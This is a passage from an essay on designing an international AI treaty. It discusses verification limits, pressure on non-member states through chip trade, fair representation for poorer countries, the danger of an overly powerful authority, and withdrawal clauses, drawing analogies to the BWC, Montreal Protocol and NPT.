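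Even imperfect verification would be better than none. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union signed it but secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years. The parallel with AI is worrying because in both fields the same laboratory can do legitimate and forbidden work. A first AI agreement might therefore cover only what the parties can check, such as very large training runs, and leave finer limits on capability until inspectors have better tools.

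### Outsiders, unequal votes and too much power

Any country outside the agreement could host developers who want to avoid it. Members can discourage this by refusing to sell that country chips or buy its AI services. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted trade with non-members, and every country eventually joined. This should work while a few countries control the supply of advanced chips, but it gives other countries a reason to make their own, so the leverage may not last.

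Poorer countries complain that they would live with the consequences of a catastrophe but have little influence over the companies or governments that might cause one. Mineur and colleagues see fair representation as a practical condition of legitimacy, and cite the vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example of unfair representation. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty brought in many countries without nuclear weapons by promising them help with peaceful nuclear technology, but they have complained ever since that the nuclear powers kept their arsenals. An AI agreement could similarly offer computing power and access to safe models in return for compliance, but its founders should expect the same resentment if they keep the most capable systems for themselves.

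An international authority could also become too strong. A body that can forbid a training run anywhere could protect its founders' companies from competition, and if it set the wrong limit, no country could show that a different one worked better. Strategic Foresight Group's proposal avoids much of this danger because it has no central regulator (ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026)), but it leaves each government to enforce the compact against its own companies. The plan for a joint laboratory and a prohibition carries far more of the danger, because one institution would control both the rules and the best technology.

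A right to withdraw is the simplest protection against abuse, but it also lets a country that wants to break the rules leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. If an AI treaty had the same notice period, and a country complied until its last day as a member and then began a 90-day training run, the others would have about six months' warning before the run finished. That is enough time to cut off the country's chip supplies, but probably not to negotiate a new treaty.
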